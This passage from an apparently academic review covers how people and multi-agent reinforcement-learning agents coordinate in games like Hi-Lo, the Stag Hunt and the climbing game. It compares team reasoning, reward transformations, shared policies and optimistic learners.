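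Players might choose 10 simply because it stands out, so a second experiment made other numbers best. In the easiest of three games, prime numbers paid their full value when matched and the others paid half, which made 7 the best number. In the next, the best number was 8, but players had to work out 8!/7! to find it. In the hardest, the best number was 5, and players had to recognize that 59,049 is 9 to the fifth power. Bardsley and Ule hoped that harder calculations would make players doubt their partners and choose low numbers instead.

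With a human partner, 14 of 30 players picked the best number in the first game, 14 of 28 in the second and 16 of 32 in the third. The same people then played with a computer that they knew would pick the best number, and again only 44 of the 90 picked it, presumably because many of the others couldn't find it. Of those who picked it with the computer, 83 per cent had also picked it with a human partner. Some players were more cautious with a human, since 26 of the 35 who changed their number had gone lower with the human than with the computer.

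Bardsley and Ule also checked a model in which players make noisy best replies to each other's noisy choices. With the amount of noise estimated in earlier experiments, the model predicts that 1, 2 and 3 are each more likely to be chosen than any higher number in all four games. It makes 10 the most likely choice in the original game only if the noise is less than half that amount, and even then it has a second equilibrium that favours the low numbers.

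These results count against any theory in which people coordinate by responding to random choice. They don't count against Stackelberg reasoning, because a partner who foresaw a 10 would also choose a 10.

### Games that separate all the theories

To tell Stackelberg reasoning from team reasoning, Colman and colleagues used games in which the players' payoffs differed. In their first experiment 68 people at the University of Leicester played eight games with three options and four with four, for money. One three-option game worked like this for the player choosing a row:

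- Option B had the highest average payoff, 2, so a level-1 player would choose it. A level-2 player would too.
- Option A would pay her 3 if her partner made his best reply, more than B or C would, so a Stackelberg reasoner would choose it.
- Option C was her part in the outcome with the highest total, in which she got 2 and her partner got 5.

B attracted 28 players, A 25 and C 15. Across all the games, the choices fitted the theories in these proportions (the figures for three options are estimates, because two theories always shared a prediction):

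| Theory | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 1 | 37% | 46% |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | 31% | 18% |
| Team reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 2 | 11% | 9% |

A second experiment with 59 new players gave very similar results. Colman and colleagues conclude that level-1, Stackelberg and team reasoning each explain part of how people coordinate. That conclusion is generous to team reasoning, because a player who picked at random among four options would match its prediction 25 per cent of the time.

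It is also an unfavorable test of team reasoning. In the game above, both players would get 3 if both chose A, whereas C gives the row player less than that so that her partner can have more. A team that seeks mutual advantage, as Sugden's does, could well reject C, and so could anyone who dislikes getting less than their partner. Unequal payoffs let the experimenters separate four theories, but they also reintroduced disagreements about fairness and group objectives that equal payoffs avoid.

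Level-1 choices may not always come from level-1 reasoning either. In the first experiment, the reason players rated most highly was avoiding the worst payoff. A player who avoided any option that might pay zero, and otherwise chose at random, would match the level-1 prediction 47 per cent of the time.

### When the best plan changes

Team reasoners should also change their plan as soon as another plan becomes better for the group. Lahno and Lahno tested this with 103 students in Frankfurt (*Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination*, 2014). Fixed pairs first played five rounds of Hi-Lo, in which matching on red paid each player €5 and matching on blue paid each €4. All but one pair matched on red throughout.

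They then played one more round, in which a die roll could force a player to choose blue. Each player learned the result of her own roll but not her partner's. The table shows what each player would expect to earn if both planned to choose red, and how many of the players who were free to choose chose red. Planning to choose blue always paid €4.

| Who might have to choose blue | Expected from the red plan | Chose red |
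|---|---|---|
| One player, with a chance of 1/6 | €4.17 | 81% |
| Both players, each with a chance of 1/6 | €3.58 | 67% |
| One player, with a chance of 1/3 | €3.33 | 42% |

In the second case, the pair should switch to blue, as Bacharach's circumspect team reasoners would, but two thirds stayed with red. In the third case, a team reasoner should choose blue in either role. Among players who had faced the die and escaped, 54 per cent chose red, compared with 33 per cent of their partners.

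Lahno and Lahno suggest that people stuck to a habit and used private information that a team plan has to ignore. Suppose each player expects her partner to choose red out of habit, when he can, with probability p. In the third case, a player who has escaped the die should choose red if p is above 4/9, but her partner, who doesn't know whether she escaped, should choose it only if p is above 2/3. Any p between 4/9 and 2/3 therefore produces the difference between the roles.

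The results also bear on when a team should evaluate its plans, which Pacuit and Roy left open. In the second case, the red plan is worth €3.58 before the dice roll. It is worth €4.17 to a player who has just learned that she is free to choose, because only her partner might still have to choose blue. People who thought about the pair, but evaluated the plans after learning they were free to choose, would have stayed with red.

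The samples are too small to distinguish between these explanations. Neither the 67 per cent nor the 42 per cent differs reliably from half, and the gap between the roles could be due to chance. Only the 81 per cent is a clear result, and habit, cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning all predict it.

### Looking beyond the choices

Since several theories can predict the same choice, *Testing team reasoning* looked for a link between group identification and coordination, which only team reasoning predicts. The first of its two experiments was run online with 632 students and used ten sets of cards like Schelling's. One set showed 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 6. A player who expects their partner to choose at random would take a 10. A team reasoner would take the 6, because the pair's expected payoff is 6 if both choose it, compared with 3.3 if both pick among the 10s and 4.5 if both pick among the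 9s.

The researchers tried to make half the players feel like a group. These players counted words like "we" and "our" in a passage, had partners of the same nationality and political preference, and shared a die roll that could treble both players' winnings. The others counted words like "they" and had separate rolls. The treatment had no detectable effect on how people played. Across all players, the correlation between feeling close to the partner and choosing as a team reasoner would was 0.18. This is weak support for the idea that closeness leads to team reasoning, and the players rated their closeness after the game, so working out how to coordinate may have made them feel closer.

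In the laboratory follow-up, strangers used a team-reasoning strategy more often than friends did. This study gives better evidence on whether such differences come from the people or the situation, because everyone brought a friend and the experimenters varied who played with a friend and who with a stranger. The two groups should therefore have contained similar kinds of people, which suggests that the partner affected how they reasoned. However, the researchers found the strategies by searching the data afterwards, so the result needs repeating.

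Bardsley and Ule recommend qualitative or neurological research to study players' reasoning more directly. But even an accurate report from a player might not identify a single way of reasoning. In Colman and colleagues' first experiment, 79 per cent of players said they had used more than one reason in the same game, and some had started with Stackelberg reasoning before switching to something easier.

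## Altered rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Experimenters cannot observe a person's utilities, so they have to infer from her choices whether she cares about her partner or reasons as part of a team. Part of this problem disappears with a learning agent, because the programmer writes the reward and decides exactly how much weight it gives to what others receive. Most of the formulas researchers use for this weighting come from the psychology and economics of social preferences.

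### From the effective matrix to a reward

McKee and colleagues took theirs from Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory. The environment's rewards are the given matrix. A formula inside the agent transforms them, and the agent learns from the result, which plays the part of the effective matrix. The formula starts with a reward angle:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

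Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and learns from

own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

where w sets the cost of missing the target. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a projection:

own reward × cos(angle) + average reward of the others × sin(angle)

The projection is the weighted sum that psychologists use. The older formula penalises an agent when the distribution of rewards differs from its target, whatever the size of the rewards. An agent with a 45-degree target therefore receives no penalty for an equal split, even if the rewards are very low.

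The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. For an agent at 45 degrees, with w = 2 and angles in radians, the two formulas give:

| Formula | Both cooperate | Agent defects alone | Agent cooperates alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward angle | 3 | 2.92 | −0.08 | 2 |
| Projection | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 2.83 |

The projection makes cooperation the dominant strategy. The reward-angle formula produces a Stag Hunt, much as inequity aversion does, so the agent should cooperate only if its partner is very likely to. Two agents with the same "prosocial" setting can therefore face different games, depending on which of the two is used.

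In Hi-Lo, both matched outcomes lie at 45 degrees, so the projection only rescales the payoffs. Both equilibria therefore remain, as Duijf's theorem on social value orientations implies.

The reward-angle formula subtracts the same penalty from both matches, so it can't change their order. A mismatch gives each player 0, which leaves the angle undefined, so the programmer has to choose the penalty for that case. The choice makes no difference for a 45-degree target, because matching carries no penalty and both equilibria remain. With other targets, one equilibrium can disappear. If the target is 90 degrees, w is 2 and a mismatch carries no penalty, the penalty for matching is 1.57. Each player then gets 0.43 for matching on Hi, −0.57 for matching on Lo and 0 for a mismatch, which makes Hi dominant.

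Duijf's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the penalty isn't a weighted sum of payoffs. But the agent avoids Lo only because the formula assigns a higher reward to getting nothing than to getting an equal share of a small amount. Multiplying every payoff by ten brings the Lo equilibrium back. With the weights that McKee and colleagues used in 2020, 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty for matching would be at most 0.16 (with angles in radians), which is too small to remove the Lo equilibrium even with the original payoffs.

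### What the SVO agents did

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on two games, with five agents playing at a time. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples regrows as long as one apple is left, so the agent that takes the last apple destroys the patch. The table gives each population's average collective return, followed by its equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

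| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The 45-degree agents achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. The formula makes this less surprising, because five agents with no apples are perfectly equal. The altruists did much better in total, but a few of them collected most of the apples while the rest did the work. McKee and colleagues compare this with Kelley and Thibaut's remark that when one person acts on a prosocial transformation, the other often does better by acting on his own given outcomes than by becoming prosocial too.

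They conclude that diverse populations learn better policies than uniform ones. The evidence for this is weaker than the bottom row suggests, because they trained no uniform population at 75 degrees. At 45 degrees, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference to the collective return. The successful agents in Cleanup may have done well more because of their high average angle than because of their diversity.

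The 2022 study used the projection in a two-player game called Coins. Picking up any coin gives a player a reward of 1, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also reduces that player's reward by 2. Once an agent's angle exceeds 26.6 degrees, the other player's loss outweighs its own gain, so it should leave such coins alone. Agents at 0 degrees took coins of both colours, and their collective return stayed near zero. Agents at 45 degrees learned to avoid the other player's coins. People who played with both kinds rated the 45-degree agents as much warmer, and the warmer an agent seemed, the more often people chose to play another round with it instead of alone. An agent can easily show consideration in Coins because it can spare its partner's coins without predicting what the partner will do.

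### Envy and guilt in the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned Fehr and Schmidt's utility function into a reward, with the same penalties for being behind (α) and for being ahead (β). The original model compares final payoffs, but agents in a grid world collect apples at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

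new total = γλ × old total + current reward

Here γ is the discount on later rewards and λ controls how fast the past fades.

Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.05 would be too small, since joint cooperation needs at least one third. But in these games the agent is penalized at every step for as long as its lead lasts. If γλ is 0.95, for example, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the totals over time. An agent that stays ahead of all the others then loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 in penalties for the apple, exactly what it earned (ignoring discounting).

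Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Cleanup and on Harvest, an earlier relative of HarvestPatch. Agents could also fine one another, which reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The β term, a simple model of guilt, worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river, because producing new apples for the others was the quickest way to reduce a lead in reward that the β term penalized. In Harvest, the α term, a model of envy, helped much more. Even one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, though the fines wasted a great deal of reward.

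They also delayed the extra reward, and the benefit disappeared. The altered reward therefore did more than change what was worthwhile in the long run. It also gave the agent early feedback about a problem whose consequences would otherwise arrive much later. In Hi-Lo, neither agent is ever ahead, so the altered reward would provide no such feedback.

### Altruism and fairness together

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two kinds of concern. The paper has a 2022 conference heading, and the authors posted it in July 2026. For two agents with positive rewards, their formula is

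utility = [a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula that is ρ = 1.) They apply it to returns, so the agent learns from how the rest of the game turns out instead of from who is ahead so far.

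With the settings used for Cleanup (a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2), exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 1.58, and cooperating with a defector is worth 2.74. Joint cooperation is still worth 3 and joint defection 2, so cooperation is dominant.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning action failed half the time. They ran each method ten times.

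| Reward | Collective reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

The combined reward also scored highest in Harvest, at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion, though the experiment used only one random seed. Inequity aversion did worse than selfishness, unlike in Hughes and colleagues' groups of five, so its value probably depends a good deal on the group and the settings.

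The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because the new method also puts more weight on the other agent and uses returns. The effects are clearer in separate trials, where lowering a made the agents clean more, while lowering ρ hardly affected how much they cleaned but spread the work and the apples more evenly. A very low a brought back the lopsided division of labour that McKee and colleagues found among altruists.

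None of this affects Hi-Lo, because the formula leaves equal payoffs as they are.

### Sharing rewards within a team

A designer can also share rewards among some agents and not others. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into teams and gave each agent the average reward of its team. They analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and an agent meets a teammate with probability ν but can't tell beforehand. The condition for cooperation follows in three steps:

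1. Against a teammate, cooperating raises the pair's average by (b − c)/2.
2. Against an outsider, it simply costs c.
3. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c, which simplifies to ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, c is 1 and b is 2, so ν must be at least two thirds. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of one third, because an agent that gives half the weight to its partner's payoff two thirds of the time gives it one third of the weight on average.

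In the experiments, the agents could see which team a partner belonged to, so their best policy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders. They learned this policy with five teams of six, c = 1 and b = 2. When b was 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders as well. The altered payoffs do not explain this, since defecting would still have earned their own team more. One likely reason is that the gain from defecting was already small, and averaging it over the team left each agent with only one sixth of a point, which is easy to miss.

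In Cleanup with six agents, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then allowed mixtures:

altered reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average

with weights that add up to one. Agents with all the weight on the population average earned 230 each per episode. Moving a fifth of the weight to their own reward raised this to 306, a gain of 33 per cent. With full sharing, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, but with a little self-interest two cleaned and four picked.

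The agents with fully shared rewards would also have gained from the second arrangement. They had settled on a joint plan that was worse for all of them, as measured by their shared reward. The same problem arises in Hi-Lo, a much simpler setting. Some selfishness helped agents overcome it in Cleanup, but it can't help in Hi-Lo, where an agent's own reward, the team average and the population average are all the same.

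### The Stag Hunt

Take Aumann's Stag Hunt, with its payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, and let an agent put weight w on its partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own. If its partner hunts stag, hunting stag is better by 9 − 8(1 − w) = 1 + 8w. If its partner hunts rabbit, hunting rabbit is better by 7 − 8w. The agent should therefore hunt stag if the probability that its partner does so is above

(7 − 8w)/8 = 7/8 − w

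The threshold falls linearly as the learner puts more weight on its partner's payoff, from seven eighths for a selfish learner to three eighths for one that maximises the average payoff. Joint rabbit hunting is still an equilibrium at three eighths.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains why the lower threshold matters to learners. Suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, makes its best reply and revises the belief after seeing what its partner does. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both agents hunt stag and become more confident. If both start below, both end up hunting rabbits. When starting beliefs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that both begin above the threshold is 1/64 for selfish agents and 25/64 for agents that maximise the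 average. If both agents start with a belief of 1/2, they hunt rabbits if they are selfish and stag if they maximise the average.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the set of starting points leading to joint stag hunting grows with the weight either agent puts on the other's reward, and that above some weight joint stag hunting is the only outcome that can last. In Aumann's game that weight is 7/8, where the threshold reaches zero. One such agent is enough, since its partner will learn to join it. But they recommend weights of at most one half, because an agent with a higher weight may hurt itself more than it helps the other. With weights in that range, prosocial agents in Aumann's game are more likely to hunt stag, but not certain to.

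The proof covers games in which a lone rabbit hunter gets at least as much as each of two rabbit hunters. Hi-Lo does not meet this condition, because a player who chooses Lo alone gets 0, while players who both choose Lo get 1 each. An altruist always helps its partner by hunting stag, but in Hi-Lo, choosing Hi does not help a partner who has chosen Lo.

The same limit appears in a game with more players, the weak-link game, in which each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Each player's payoff increases with the lowest effort chosen and decreases with their own. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. If everyone else chooses 2, an agent that chooses 5 lowers its own payoff without raising anyone else's.

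Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the projection in a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hunting rabbit, whatever the partner does. The threshold is one half for a selfish agent, 0.18 at 60 degrees and 0.11 at 75 degrees. Selfish agents learned to hunt rabbit, while those at the larger angles mostly hunted stag. A new selfish agent trained with this mixed population learned to hunt stag with stag hunters and rabbit with rabbit hunters, because its partners' altered rewards had made it worthwhile to distinguish between them.

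### Paying a partner to change

An agent can also alter another agent's reward directly. Wei and colleagues describe a method called LIO, in which each agent learns a function that pays other agents incentives, and report that it led to a nearly optimal division of labour in social dilemmas. The receiver learns from

own reward + incentives from the others

In their 2023 paper, Radke and colleagues object that such gifts can create reward that the environment never supplied.

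Who funds a gift makes a large difference in Hi-Lo. Suppose one player offers the other a gift of g for choosing Hi. The receiver's reward for choosing Hi against Lo rises from 0 to g, so Hi becomes dominant if g is above 1, and the giver's best reply is then Hi too. But if the gift comes out of the giver's own reward, the giver keeps only 2 − g, which is less than the 1 it would get from matching on Lo. The giver can avoid this loss by promising to pay g only if the receiver chooses Hi and the giver chooses Lo. This promise makes Hi just as safe for the receiver, and since both players then choose Hi, the giver never has to pay.

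Incentives can therefore single out an action, which a general concern for others can't. But something has to determine that Hi is the action to reward. A designer who adds a bonus for Hi has already compared the two matches, and if Lo later becomes the better one, the bonus will keep the agents choosing Hi until the designer changes it. A learned incentive can adjust, but only after the giver has had enough experience of both matches to learn which has the higher payoff.

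A reward that depends only on how much each agent receives can remove a conflict of interest, as the projection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and make a risky joint plan easier to reach, as in the Stag Hunt. It can also speed up learning by making distant consequences affect the reward sooner. Once the agents' rewards agree in every outcome, more concern for one another does not help them choose between a good joint plan and a worse one.

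## Shared reward and the unit that training optimises

Radke and colleagues gave each agent its team's average reward, but each agent still improved its own policy and treated its teammates as part of the environment. A designer who trains a group chooses both the reward that each agent receives and the unit that training adjusts and scores, which can be one agent's policy or the policies of the whole group. The choice of unit is the closest thing in training to the choice between "I" and "we", and a common reward doesn't determine it.

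### Hi-Lo with a common reward

Suppose two learning agents choose Hi with probabilities p and q. They match on Hi with probability pq and on Lo with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so their expected reward is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

An independent learner holds q fixed and computes the gradient of the expected shared reward with respect to p, which is 3q − 1. It therefore raises p if q is above one third and lowers p if q is below one third. Its partner's gradient, with p held fixed, is 3p − 1.

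If both start below one third, each becomes less likely to choose Hi, which gives the other more reason to do the same, and they settle on Lo. If both start above one third, they settle on Hi. If one starts above and the other below, the two gradients add up to 3(p + q) − 2, so with equal steps the pair reaches Hi when p + q is above two thirds and Lo when it is below. Starting points drawn at random would lead to Lo two times in nine. (Other ways of representing the policy move this dividing line, but two agents that both start below one third still end up on Lo.)

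Doubling the reward doubles both gradients without changing their signs, so the boundary does not move. Sharing the reward does not move the boundary either.

In practice, most training starts from nearly random policies. At p = q = ½ both gradients are ½, so both agents learn Hi. Like a level-1 player in a cognitive hierarchy, each has only learned to respond to a partner who chooses at random. Their playing Hi is therefore no evidence of team reasoning, or even of joint training.

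Learners that start out choosing both actions equally often tend to settle on whichever action does better against a random partner. In two-by-two games like these, game theorists call the equilibrium in which both players choose that action risk-dominant. In Hi-Lo it is also the better equilibrium, but in a Stag Hunt it may not be. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a standard model of noisy independent learning in a Stag Hunt whose two equilibria are worth 4 and 3. As the noise shrinks, the learners spend 99.995 per cent of their time at the equilibrium worth 3. More data or a larger network would not solve this problem, which researchers call equilibrium selection, because the learning rule itself leads to the safer equilibrium.

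Suppose the designer trains one policy for the pair, with a separate probability for each of the four cells. The expected reward is twice the probability of (Hi, Hi) plus the probability of (Lo, Lo). Moving probability from any other cell to (Hi, Hi) always raises it, so training reaches (Hi, Hi) from any start. Two separate policies that start at Lo can't move probability to (Hi, Hi) without also causing mismatches. If each agent tries Hi with a small probability ε, they meet on Hi only ε² of the time and mismatch almost 2ε of the time, so their expected reward falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε + 3ε².

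Calculating both agents' gradients together gives the same steps the independent learners were taking, because the gradient of the common reward with respect to both policies consists of 3q − 1 and 3p − 1. Joint optimisation makes a difference here only if the procedure can compare (Hi, Hi) with (Lo, Lo) directly. Like Bacharach's benefactors, agents with a common reward can settle on an equilibrium that isn't the best plan. Garrido-Merchán proves that such an equilibrium can be worse than the best plan by any amount.

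### Selfish rewards and a copied policy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, let p and q be the probabilities of cooperating. The first agent's expected reward is

3pq + p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 − p + 2q

An independent learner's gradient is −1 whatever its partner does, so it learns to defect.

Suppose instead that both players run copies of one policy, and that training scores the policy by how well a copy does against another copy. Then q equals p, the expected reward is 2 + p, and the gradient is +1, so the policy learns to cooperate. The rewards are unchanged and the score still counts only what one player receives, but the unit that training optimises is now the shared policy.

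| What training improves | Prisoner's Dilemma, own rewards | Prisoner's Dilemma, average reward | Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy alone | Defect (gradient −1) | Cooperate (gradient ½) | Hi or Lo, depending on the start |
| One copied policy, as a whole | Cooperate (gradient 1) | Cooperate (gradient 1) | Hi or Lo, depending on the start |
| Probabilities of the four cells | Undefined until someone picks an objective for the pair | Cooperate | Hi |

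The copied policy follows what the economist John Roemer calls Kantian optimisation. In lecture slides from 2018, he contrasts two players of a symmetric game. The Nash player asks what is best for her given what the others are doing, while the Kantian asks which single strategy she would most like everybody to play. Roemer says that Kantian optimisation is not altruism, and in *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2015) he presents it as a different way of optimising. The moralists discussed earlier in connection with Hi-Lo turn the same idea into a preference.

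Critics quoted in *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* call the Kantian question magical thinking when a person uses it to decide what to do, because one person's choice doesn't make anybody else choose the same. This objection has little force against training one policy for two players, since changing the policy changes what both of them do.

### When shared parameters are not a shared unit

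Many systems train one network and let every agent use it, a practice called parameter sharing. This usually differs from the copied policy because the update pools all the agents' experience but credits each agent's reward only to that agent's own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with selfish rewards, each player's experience contributes −1 for cooperating, so the shared network learns to defect. To get the Kantian result, the update has to credit the first player's reward to both players' actions, which gives −1 + 2 = 1. A cruder method that also works is to change the network at random, let copies play each other, and keep the change if the score goes up.

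With a common reward the distinction disappears, because training already credits every agent's action with the same reward. Pooled parameter sharing then does improve the copied policy as a whole. But a designer who introduces a common reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma has also changed the payoffs.

The −1 + 2 can also be read in two ways. It is how much one player's reward changes when both players change their behaviour and, because the game is symmetric, also how much the players' total reward changes when only one of them does. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that, in symmetric games, an update that assumes the opponent mirrors one's own policy is the same as self-play with shared rewards. The same training step can therefore count as a change of unit or as a payoff transformation, and someone who saw only the resulting network could not tell which the designer intended.

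Ordinary self-play doesn't reliably produce cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a policy can respond to the previous round, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that policy-gradient learners cooperated robustly only when the payoffs made cooperation dominant. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that independent learning can still succeed there with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the initial estimates are high enough, the learners move from constant defection to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round.

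Sharing a network also leaves open what the network should learn. *DelAC* (Lee and Hung, 2026) gives each team of identical agents a single "delegate" network and trains it towards a Nash equilibrium in which teammates all use the same strategy. The program that finds the equilibrium has no objective to maximise, so it does not select better equilibria over worse ones.

### What a copied policy can't do

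In Hi-Lo, a copied policy that plays Hi with probability p earns 1 − 2p + 3p², with a gradient of 6p − 2. Training therefore leads to Hi if p starts above one third and to Lo if it starts below, just as it does for two independent learners. Changing the unit that training optimises solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is not enough to guarantee Hi in Hi-Lo if training only follows the gradient in small steps.

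Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a general result about such policies. Suppose agents with a common reward share a policy that no small change can improve. Then no agent could raise the reward by switching to any other policy alone. The idea of the proof is short:

1. Suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action.
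2. Let all the agents shift a tiny amount of probability to that action.
3. Almost always, at most one of them will actually behave differently as a result, and that change is an improvement.
4. The shared policy could therefore have been improved by a small change, which contradicts the assumption.

The result is reassuring about stability, but also means that retraining one agent at a time can't improve on a poor shared policy. In experiments with small random games and coordination games, Emmons and colleagues found that a single run of local search sometimes had only a 24 per cent chance of reaching the best solution they knew of. The best of ten runs reached it at least 87 per cent of the time.

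It is also hard to give agents different jobs when they all run copies of one policy. In one example, two identical taxis can each drive to either of two groups of passengers, and the team gets a reward of 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. The best a shared policy can do is have each taxi choose a group by coin toss, which averages 1.5. A team reasoner who could tell the taxis apart would send one to each group.

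### Learning the Kantian answer

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns the Kantian question into a version of Q-learning. Each agent estimates the return from each action, assuming that all agents take it. After each step, the agent sees its own reward and one bit indicating whether all agents chose the same action. It updates its estimate for that action only when they did. In any symmetric game, the estimates converge to the correct values.

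In Hi-Lo, as long as the agents had matched on each action often enough, an agent would end up comparing a payoff of 2 for matching on Hi with 1 for matching on Lo, and would choose Hi whatever its initial estimates. This method works where the gradient fails because the agent compares the two matches directly.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kant-Q learned always to cooperate from each agent's own reward. Independent Q-learners defected when they received their own rewards and cooperated when they received the average. A harder test was a simulated fishery, in which the stock doubles every month up to a limit and collapses if the agents take too much. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month for ever. The results for five agents over a year were:

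| Method | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) | Equality of catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, 10% random actions | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Average reward, 50% random actions | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Own reward | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |

With 200 agents, Kant-Q with shared exploration again caught 120 tons each, while the agents with the average reward caught 48 at most.

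Much of this success comes from shared exploration. The agents start with the same random seed, so they all try the same action on every training step. The other methods explored independently, and Kant-Q did badly when its agents also explored independently, because five agents rarely choose the same action by chance. The fishery results therefore support the Kantian rule combined with shared exploration more than the rule alone.

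The method also depends on its partners. Against an agent that always defects, a Kant-Q learner never updates its estimate for cooperation, so its behaviour depends partly on that estimate's initial value. It also cannot detect that it is being exploited. If two common actions are equally good, the agents can keep choosing different actions indefinitely.

### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the standard test of equilibrium selection in 1998. In their climbing game, both agents receive the number in the cell:

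| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

(A, A) is the best plan for the pair. But against a random partner, the row agent averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, and C is also the column agent's best choice. Two independent learners will therefore tend to begin at (C, C), worth 5. From there the column agent can improve to 6 by switching to B, and the row agent can then improve to 7 by also switching to B. At (B, B) neither can improve alone. If the partner chooses only between A and B, A is the row agent's best reply only if the partner picks A more than 77 per cent of the time.

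This trap is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner rates an action by how well it does across all the actions its partner currently tries, so it prefers an action that is fairly good with most of them to one that is excellent only with the right one. As in Hi-Lo, sharing rewards can't help. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game, with the rows in a different order, to test whether a new algorithm can escape a local optimum.

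### Optimistic learners

The simplest solution is for each agent to ignore bad results. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000 that an agent should rate each action by the best return it has produced. In the climbing game, the row agent then rates A at 11, B at 7 and C at 6. The column agent also rates A highest, so both choose A. In Hi-Lo, both agents rate Hi at 2 and Lo at 1.

This rating is the maximum over all the partner's possible actions, which is Duijf's participatory function with no weight on the agent's own payoff. The agent doesn't need a concept of a team or a record of its partner's actions. Training improves each agent separately, yet the agents reach the team's best plan.

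Like Duijf's function, the rule is weak when several plans are equally good. It also fails to distinguish a partner's bad choice from bad luck. Suppose matching on Lo yields 3 one time in three and nothing otherwise, so it still averages 1. An optimist who has seen the 3 once will prefer Lo to the reliable 2 from Hi.

Later methods are only partly optimistic. Lenient learners ignore low rewards early in training but do so less as training continues. Hysteretic learners revise an estimate quickly after a good result and slowly after a bad one. If a hysteretic learner in Hi-Lo gives good results ten times the weight of bad ones, it comes to prefer Hi once its partner chooses Hi about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent under equal weighting. Garrido-Merchán describes these methods as devices for selecting an equilibrium rather than improvements in learning. That seems right, since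 they add no information about the game.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this family a firmer basis. Their agents rate an action by the average of e^(βr), where r is the return and β sets the appetite for risk. In Hi-Lo, Hi gets the higher rating when

q·e^(2β) + (1 − q) > (1 − q)·e^β + q

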